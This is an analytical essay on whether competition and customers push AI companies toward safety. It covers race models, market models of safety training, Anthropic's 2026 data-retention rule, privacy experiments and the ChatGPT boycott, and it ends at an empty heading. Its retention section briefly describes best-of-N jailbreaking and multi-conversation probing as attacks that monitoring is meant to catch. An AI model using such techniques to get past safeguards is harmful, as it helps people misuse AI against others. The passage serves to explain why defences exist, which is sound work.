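Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose to be completely safe, as it would like to, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if the leader succeeded. The table shows the follower's choice at several levels of the leader's safety.

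| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it cuts safety enough to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | almost 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | almost 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | almost 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | almost 0.1 |

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6, the highest at which the follower gains nothing by cutting corners. The chance of disaster is 40%, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower. The race leaves both worse off, since they would have had 1 and 0.5 if both had been completely safe.

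More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

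| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room for safety. This does not hold when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. A different model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is consistent with the table. In that model, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

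More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Teams without this knowledge choose a level of safety suited to an average race, whereas a leader that sees a close rival has to cut its safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, though, knowing every team's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

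In the model, nobody buys anything before the race ends, so a team can't gain by earning customers' trust. Its only reason to be safe is that it doesn't want to cause a disaster. The model also assumes one race with one finish, and that teams set their safety levels once.

### Why companies might still hold back

Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead without ever winning for good. In that case they deal with each other repeatedly, and a company has reason to cooperate early to build trust and avoid retaliation. By cooperation Askell and colleagues mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, while still competing on everything else. They list five things that make it likelier:

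- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Companies gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- Companies lose a lot if all of them cut corners.

A game from recent experiments helps show how these factors interact. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes two companies that choose between safe and unsafe development in each of about nine rounds. The company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100, but unsafe choices raise the winner's risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the average payoffs for companies that always make the same choice. If an always-unsafe company has a 40% risk of losing everything when it wins or ties, the payoffs are roughly as follows.

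| A company's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 59 | 5 |
| Company is unsafe | 73 | 41 |

Each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were safe (59 each) than if both were unsafe (41 each). If the risk of a setback is above about 52%, both being safe also becomes a stable outcome, and above about 92% it is the only one. As the paper's title indicates, falling behind drove participants towards unsafe choices, much as it does the follower in the race model.

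Suppose some customers care about safety and move business worth 20 from an unsafe company to a safe one. An unsafe company with a safe rival now gets 53 instead of 73, and a safe company with an unsafe rival gets 25 instead of 5. If both are unsafe, customers have no safer company to switch to, so each company still gets 41. A company now does better by being safe if it is at least 72% confident that its rival will be safe too. But if the customers' business were worth only 10, a company would still do better by being unsafe, whatever its rival did. Customers who reward safety only a little may therefore have no effect on the race.

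Askell and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that companies have more reason to cooperate when customers pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones. But this requires that customers can tell which company is safe before any company wins the prize.

Fear of a disaster might also slow companies down without pressure from customers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, among others, supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits. When this risk is low, the companies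 race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, holding back is the only stable outcome.

This is more hopeful than the earlier race model, because each company can change its speed in response to the other. It also reverses that model's lesson about knowledge, because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If companies can hide their newest AI models for a while, one that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness is therefore dangerous if it only reveals to a leader that the race is close, but useful if it lets each company check that the other is still holding back and speed up if it isn't.

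However, the companies in this model hold back only to protect their own profits. They would have no reason to slow down to prevent a disaster that hurt other people but left those profits intact. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also took losses to society into account.

### What happens to demand for an AI that cannot cheat?

A customer may also want a safeguard because of how it makes other people behave. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) imagine people who use AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with strangers. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Both sides see which AI the other has chosen before they act.

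Some people in the model are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if the other side is likely to. Nobody can tell which kind of person a stranger is, so even two conditional cooperators may defect out of caution. Choosing the moral AI solves this problem because its user can't back out of cooperating, so a conditional cooperator on the other side will cooperate too.

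In Ao and Wu's numerical example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators, but with the moral AI, some cooperation occurs once they make up more than a sixth.

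Selfish people can see the moral AI too, and they exploit it. Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Because this is below the 50% threshold, the model has only one stable outcome, in which 70% of conditional cooperators choose the moral AI. Leaving aside personal satisfaction, conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average, and selfish people about 2.1. Ao and Wu assume that the kind of person who earns more becomes more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer and fewer of them choose the moral AI. By the time they are down to a sixth of the population, nobody chooses it and everybody defects, even though the moral AI did what its users wanted.

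Ao and Wu then change the model in three ways. In one version, people only sometimes see which AI the other side is using. This makes the commitment worth less, so people abandon the moral AI sooner, but more conditional cooperators remain. If people see the other side's AI 80% of the time, the decline stops at about 21% of the population instead of 17%.

In another version, the moral AI occasionally fails to restrain its user. A small failure rate makes the AI more attractive, because others still respond to the visible commitment while the user can sometimes defect. People therefore keep using it for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further, stopping at about 15.5% when the failure rate is 10%.

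The most important change lets people refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI. This makes possible a stable outcome in which everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people choose it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns the same amount, 3, so conditional cooperators no longer become rarer and demand for the moral AI lasts.

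But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this. Other stable outcomes still favour selfish people, and none favours conditional cooperators. Some of the bad outcomes occur even when conditional cooperators are so rare that nobody would use the moral AI in the original model. The outcome depends on what people expect others to do, so a society would probably need a shared norm or rule against dealing with unconstrained agents to avoid the bad ones.

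Ao and Wu's result concerns how AI agents treat the people they deal with, and no company in the model makes a pledge or decides whether to withdraw one. The decline also depends on preferences changing across a whole population, which probably happens much more slowly than AI products are replaced. The more useful lesson for companies is that a bank could give even selfish users a reason to choose constrained agents by refusing to deal with any others, but not by admiring constrained agents while still dealing with everyone.

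### Winning customers or winning the market

Whether competition helps a company keep its promises depends largely on when customers can judge the quality of what they buy. If customers can compare quality and leave, a company that takes a shortcut soon loses sales. More rivals make that loss larger, as long as a price war doesn't wipe out the profit a company earns by being trusted.

If instead the first company to reach some level of capability takes most of the market, extra rivals mainly make the race closer. Customers may discover afterwards that the winner cut corners, but by then they have no comparable supplier to move to. The companies that lost have few customers left to keep their promises to.

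An AI company can sell its current model to customers who test it and also be racing to build the next one. Competition can then make the current model more reliable while making a promise to delay the next one harder to keep. A good record on reliability is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause.

The two situations differ less if no lead lasts. A company that gets ahead by cutting corners still has to win customers the following year, so its reputation keeps some of its value. The danger is greatest when companies believe the next lead will be permanent, because that belief makes future customers seem unimportant even if it is wrong.

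## Will customers pay for safety that mostly protects other people?

An AI model can harm the business that pays for it. It may leak the firm's data, give the firm's clients wrong answers or, when working on its own as an agent, delete files it was supposed to sort. It can also harm people who never bought it, for example by helping someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, or by acting outside anyone's control.

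Customers who care only about their own costs will pay no more for a safeguard than it saves them, however much it protects other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 a year per customer to provide, and each year saves that customer $4 and other people $50. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but the customer will pay at most $4, so the company can't cover its cost by selling the safeguard. If it saved the customer $12 instead, the company could charge enough to cover the cost, and other people would get their $50 of protection for free.

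The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a market failure. Its example is an AI system that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If ten thousand people each lose a little, probably none of them will sue. It may also be impossible to tell which tool mattered when a criminal used several. The law could in principle make companies pay for the damage, but it is unclear how well this would work when a developer, an application builder, a business and a user share responsibility.

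With misuse, the customer may even be the one causing the harm, and such a customer would pay for weaker safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, scams, surveillance, influence campaigns and weapons development.

Loss of control is different because it could hurt buyers along with everyone else. But each business bears only a tiny share of that risk and hardly changes it by switching suppliers.

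### What competing businesses will pay for

When accidents do cost the buyer money, a market can produce a good deal of safety. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice to customers who want to cancel a booking. An agency then loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, so its only reason to make the model safer is that the agencies will pay more for it.

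The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add to its own version.
4. The firms compete for consumers.

At every step, the companies anticipate what will happen in the later ones.

A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training behind the firm's version of the model and a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The parameter b determines how expensive accidents are, and β determines how quickly training reduces them. The provider's training counts for less than the firm's own because the firm has better data about its own business, as a travel agency does about travel bookings.

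If β is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, so each further doubling saves less than the one before. A firm that does some of its own training stops when more would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

N = √(Ab/λ),

where λ is the price of training and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to a fall in its costs.

Competition can make A larger for each firm than it is for the industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because its rivals lose them. Once every agency has paid for the training, none has an advantage. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profit.

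The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms, with β equal to 1. Similarity runs from 0, when consumers do not see the products as substitutes, to 1, when they see them as interchangeable.

| Similarity of the firms' products | Safety training compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
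| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Market welfare here means industry profit plus what consumers gain from the products. It excludes the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so the 9% in the last column does not mean the firms have made their models too safe.

Tsoy finds, however, that more competition can reduce total investment in safety. A firm with more rivals sells less, so it saves less by making its model safer.

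### Why the provider may do too little

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, so it may not recover the cost. Suppose extra training would cost $1 million and would be worth $150,000 to each of ten firms. Together they would gain $1.5 million, so they would be willing to split the cost. But each firm bargains alone, after the provider has spent the money. If the two sides bargain equally well, the provider gets half of each firm's gain, or $750,000 in all. The provider can foresee this, so it doesn't do the training.

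The provider does not always fall short of the level that would maximise industry profit, because competition makes each firm value a safer model more than the industry as a whole does. Even when it does fall short, the finished products may be just as safe. In Tsoy's model, firms that do their own training bring the provider's model up to the same total whatever the provider did, so the shortfall wastes money without making the products less safe. They become less safe only if the firms add no training, which is probably common in practice, since a small business is likely to use a model more or less as it arrives.

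The form of the fee also affects investment in safety. A charge for each use discourages firms from using the model, which leaves less profit for them and the provider to divide. The provider therefore earns more from a flat subscription and invests more in safety.

Tsoy also considers what happens if a regulator sets a minimum standard. If the standard applies to the firms' finished products and is stricter than what the market would deliver, total safety rises, and the provider does at least as much training as before. If it applies to the provider's model, firms may cut back their own training, but never by enough to reduce total safety. A moderate standard for the provider can even raise the industry's profit, because the provider then does training that the firms wanted but could not arrange to pay for together. A very strict standard may make the model unprofitable, so that firms refuse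 to adopt it or the provider leaves the market. These results assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

### What if the buyer does not bear the cost?

Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. These errors are common enough for a firm to learn how much training reduces them. A firm couldn't learn this way how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, because it might see only one or none.

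The model counts harm to third parties only to the extent that the firm is fined or loses reputation for it. The formula for N gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a firm bears only a quarter of the cost of its accidents and strangers bear the rest, it does half as much safety training as it would if it bore the whole cost, and has twice as many accidents. If it bears 1% of the cost, it does a tenth of the training and has ten times as many accidents.

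The model therefore gives good reason to expect banks to pay for a chatbot that does not mislead their clients, but no reason to expect them to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from building a weapon. Anthropic tested something close to this in 2026, when it introduced a safeguard that mainly benefited other people and that many of its business customers disliked.

### A safeguard that customers did not want

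Many businesses with sensitive information had zero data retention arrangements, under which the AI provider discards their prompts and the model's responses after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and responses for both, even if a customer reached the model through another company's cloud.

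Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system that doesn't keep any record of earlier requests can't connect the two conversations.

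Anthropic's staff could not read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in cases such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic also said it would not train models on the data and would delete it after 30 days, unless its systems had flagged the content or the law required Anthropic to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, it could keep flagged content for up to two years.

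The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already retained. It affected the businesses that had arranged for Anthropic not to keep theirs. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode those agreements and that the businesses could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

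The businesses had practical reasons to object. Many must follow rules about who may see legal files, unpublished financial information or reports on the safety of drugs. If another company starts to store such data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Thieves can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their chats.

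*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no figures. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed those questions.

Not every business objected. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's help page from June, quotes praise from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, though Anthropic had reason to choose favourable quotations.

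In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It nevertheless called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to risk losing business for a safeguard that its customers did not want. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that customers reward safety, at least this kind of safety.

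### How the companies tried to satisfy both sides

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, soon previewed an alternative for customers called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds something suspicious, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can decide whether to act. Its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

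OpenAI also criticised recent models whose providers required customers to let them retain sensitive content. It named no provider, but The Next Web observed in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that the description fitted Anthropic.

The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm that Anthropic was planning something similar, The Stack reported. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relayed a report that the company had been working on it for months with customers in regulated industries. So OpenAI's announcement probably did not start the project, but may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep customers waiting.

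Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company designed the system with more than 100 customers and discussed it with every American bank on the list of global systemically important banks. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with keys they hold. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

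Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, praised the system in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, saying his bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". Stripe, whose security chief had endorsed the original rule in June, welcomed being able to keep the logs in its own environment.

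The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic also announced a temporary exemption. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the exemption to the company's next release, Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The exemption covers eligible customers' internal business applications and certain products built on Claude, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. For everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default. Later that month, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was by then in public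 beta.

### Did Anthropic give up any safety?

Moving the data was mainly a technical solution. A pattern of misuse is just as visible in a customer's cloud account as in Anthropic's if the monitoring software can read the same records, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it works equally well in practice. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in August for not explaining how their software would read data that their staff could not see, and for not publishing an independent audit. The people whom the monitoring protects therefore had to trust that it worked well, and most of them were not customers who could switch to another company.

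The change in who investigates the warnings matters more. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could look at a suspicious conversation themselves. Under the new system, the customer can keep that job for its own staff. This works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but less well if someone in charge at the customer is using Claude to attack another company, because the warning may go to the attacker or a colleague.

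OpenAI's design should handle that case better, because OpenAI receives a limited signal and can act on it. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether Anthropic receives one too. The banks that helped design the system are unlikely to be running cyberattacks, so offering them these terms may reduce safety only slightly, but the loss could grow if Anthropic offers the same terms to businesses it knows less well.

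The temporary exemption was a concession. In August, Anthropic had called data retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. From September, it let some customers use the same model without retention, before the replacement system was ready. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore describes the exemption better than it describes the permanent system.

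Anthropic limited the risk by choosing which customers were eligible and keeping its systems for checking individual requests as they arrive. But criminals can steal passwords from large, respectable businesses too, and Anthropic warned in the same announcement that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring.

There is little evidence about how much harm the exemption might have allowed. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That could mean the safeguards on these models worked, that few criminals had tried to use the models yet, or that Anthropic missed some cases. Fable 5 had also been available for less than three of the months the report covers.

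Customers' objections helped lead Anthropic to find a way of monitoring for misuse that intrudes less on their privacy, which is a benefit of having to please them. But the objections also helped lead it to suspend, for some customers, a safeguard it had described as essential.

Customers did not show they would pay much to protect strangers. They accepted the monitoring once they could keep control of their data, and they had their own reasons to want part of it, since it can catch thieves who use their accounts. Anthropic was also fortunate that engineers could remove most of the conflict between monitoring and customers' control of their data. A company that withholds a dangerous model its customers want can't satisfy them by storing their data somewhere else.

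## Do customers leave when a company loses their trust?

Businesses that disliked Anthropic's data retention rule could stay with its older models, but most customers who think a company has behaved badly can only stay or leave. The fewer who would leave, the more profit the company needs from each customer to keep its promise. In the earlier example, keeping a $10 promise required a yearly profit of $12 per customer if half would leave, but $210 if only 5% would.

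Asking people what they would do is not much help, at least if privacy is any guide.

### What students did for a pizza

In 2014 a project at MIT gave Bitcoin to undergraduates. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018) used the project to compare about 3,100 students' stated views on privacy with what they did.

The researchers asked the students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a free pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by entering fake addresses. Of the students who weren't offered pizza, 5.3% gave only invalid addresses, compared with about 2.5% of those who were. Students who had expressed strong views about privacy responded to the offer much like everyone else.

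That is a 54% fall, but the pizza changed the behaviour of only about three students in a hundred. More strikingly, almost 95% gave at least one valid address for no reward.

The students also had to choose one of four digital wallets, which differed in how much they exposed a user's transactions to the public, to the intermediary handling them, and to the government. The researchers shuffled the list, and students were noticeably less likely to choose the most private wallet when it wasn't listed first.

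| Whom the wallet hides transactions from | Students choosing the most private wallet when it came first | When it came lower down |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% |
| The intermediary | 29% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 8% |

Half the students also received more information about the trade-offs. They became more likely to choose the wallet that best hid their transactions from the public, but less likely to choose the one that best hid them from the intermediary. The journal version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that extra information did not make people less likely to act against their own stated preferences.

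Small inconveniences affect people's choices outside universities too. *Designing Consent* describes a field experiment with the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies. When the researchers put some options behind extra clicks, many users switched to options that were easier to reach.

In Stanford News' *Pizza over privacy?* (2017), Athey, who has consulted for Microsoft, considered whether a firm with better privacy policies would win more customers and said that "generally, the answer is no". Athey added that people usually stay with a company even after it loses or discloses their data, and attributed this only partly to laziness. The big email services, for example, had similar policies, so a user who cared about privacy had little to gain by switching.

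### When people paid for privacy

People sometimes pay for privacy if they can easily see what they are getting. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of a shopping search engine that rated each shop's privacy policy with up to four green boxes. The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, screened out those who saw little privacy risk in online shopping, and collected complete results from 48 participants.

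Each participant used a personal credit card to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy. The researchers chose the sex toy as something people might want to keep private. Each item cost about $15, and participants received $45 and could keep whatever they didn't spend. The cheapest shop had no privacy rating, and shops with better ratings charged slightly more.

Participants who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of $15.23 for the batteries, while those who saw no ratings paid $14.64, a difference of 59 cents, or about 4%. For the sex toy, the difference was 62 cents. Another group saw the same green boxes but believed the boxes rated the site's accessibility for people with poor sight. Most of that group bought from the cheapest shop, so the boxes alone did not attract buyers. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) reports that, in the published version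 of the study, 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from a high-privacy shop, against 5.6% of those who saw none.

This experiment was small, and people may spend more freely when researchers have just given them the money. Still, its results can easily be reconciled with MIT's. The search engine showed privacy as a single rating next to the price, whereas the MIT students had to weigh several kinds of privacy. Shoppers who saw no ratings mostly took the first and cheapest offer, much as the students favoured the first wallet.

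The experiments also measured different things. The pizza offer tested what people will accept for giving data away, and the shopping experiment tested what they will pay to protect it. *What is privacy worth* treats these as separate questions, and the answers can differ. The shoppers were protecting their own privacy, while the students who took the pizza were giving away their friends' privacy, which is a small case of third-party harm.

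Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, concludes from an online field experiment that people who say they value privacy and then disclose their data are responding to uncertainty about the risk. For example, a student who hands over an email address can't know whether anyone will misuse it. On this view, people may care about privacy as much as they say but have too little information to act on it.

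If so, AI customers might pay a few percent more for better protection of their own data, provided someone they trusted rated all the suppliers by the same standard. There is less reason to expect them to pay extra for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, which mostly protect other people and address a risk that is much harder to estimate.

In both experiments, people were choosing something new. Leaving a product they already use takes more effort. OpenAI's users had a reason to consider leaving in early 2026.

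### The weekend people deleted ChatGPT

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, after Anthropic had refused terms that could have allowed domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement prohibited the same uses (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*), so OpenAI had not clearly broken a promise. But many users thought it had behaved badly, and the news was hard to miss. The episode is therefore a useful test of how many customers leave when they do know what a company has done.

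The most widely quoted numbers come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

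A rise of 295% means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many people that was. Suppose an app has 100 million users, and 20,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would bring that to 79,000, or less than 0.1% of users. Even if deletions then stayed at three times their usual level for a month, the extra deletions would total 1.2 million, or 1.2% of users.

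Lee's basis for comparison, an average daily rise of 9% over the previous 30 days, can also mislead, because daily swings can produce a similar average without any overall growth. Deletions that grew by 9% every day would be 13 times as high after a month. But if they rose by half one day and fell by a third the next, they would be back where they started, with an average daily change of about 8%.

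ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but people who use a chatbot for work or study probably use it less at weekends anyway. Lee found a fall of only 2% compared with the previous week.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday 2 March, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose 3% and Claude's rose 10%. If ChatGPT had about 60 times as many daily users too, it gained about 18 times as many users that day as Claude did.

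This difference in size helps explain how the same event could have a large effect on Anthropic and a small one on OpenAI. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would grow by 60%. A small company can therefore gain a lot from being the trusted alternative, even if the company that lost the customers is barely affected.

The boycott campaign's totals don't show how many customers left. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) used one of these totals in its headline, but QuitGPT, the campaign's website, counted people who had shared the boycott on social media or joined on the site, which they could do without closing an account. Even if 700,000 people had left for good, they would have been less than 0.1% of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI had last reported in February, according to *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first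 time* (Mehta, 2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

Even so, by Monday Altman had conceded that OpenAI's Pentagon deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. A company may respond to the fear of losing customers before many have left, although Altman may have been at least as worried about staff or politicians.

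### What happened over the following months

The reaction lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower summary (Huang, 2026), reports that US uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at roughly 200% above average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a much smaller margin than before.

ChatGPT nevertheless kept growing. It passed one billion monthly users in May, by Sensor Tower's estimate. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with more than 800 million announced by Altman in October 2025. Some users may have left over the Pentagon agreement and been replaced by new ones, but any losses were too small to stop OpenAI from growing quickly.

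Subscriptions matter more than downloads to a company's income. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow American subscribers from the end of December 2025 to the end of June 2026. Of the 40,857 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the start, 80.4% still subscribed to ChatGPT at the end, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had paid for both.

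So about a fifth of the larger group left ChatGPT, for any reason, during a period that included the boycott. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, which would make the true share higher. Without the same figure for an earlier six months, we can't tell how many would have left anyway.

People who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude had an obvious alternative they already knew how to use. By June, 24.7% of them had kept only Claude, and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. This fits the idea that customers leave more readily when switching is easy, but they may simply have liked Claude better.

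Card payments also suggest that Claude's gains lasted. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports the firm Indagari's analysis of transactions by about 28 million American consumers. The number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May and kept rising after a jump in March. But OpenAI was still adding paying subscribers quickly in March, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

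Market share is harder to interpret because it depends on what one counts. Mehta gives Sensor Tower's estimates of users, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate based on visits to a website or app.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 10.3% |
| Share of visits to six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% |

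User counts don't measure how often people use each product. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once counts as one user of each. Measured by visits, ChatGPT's use was flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise, so the stall started long before the Pentagon agreement.

ChatGPT's share of users was already falling before the agreement. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, or about two percentage points a month. Three weeks before the agreement, Nolan (2026) described the challenge from Google's Gemini in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of US daily mobile users rose in June for the first time in eleven months, even though its number of users fell slightly. The boycott is therefore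 unlikely to have been the main reason for the decline.

### How much of this was trust?

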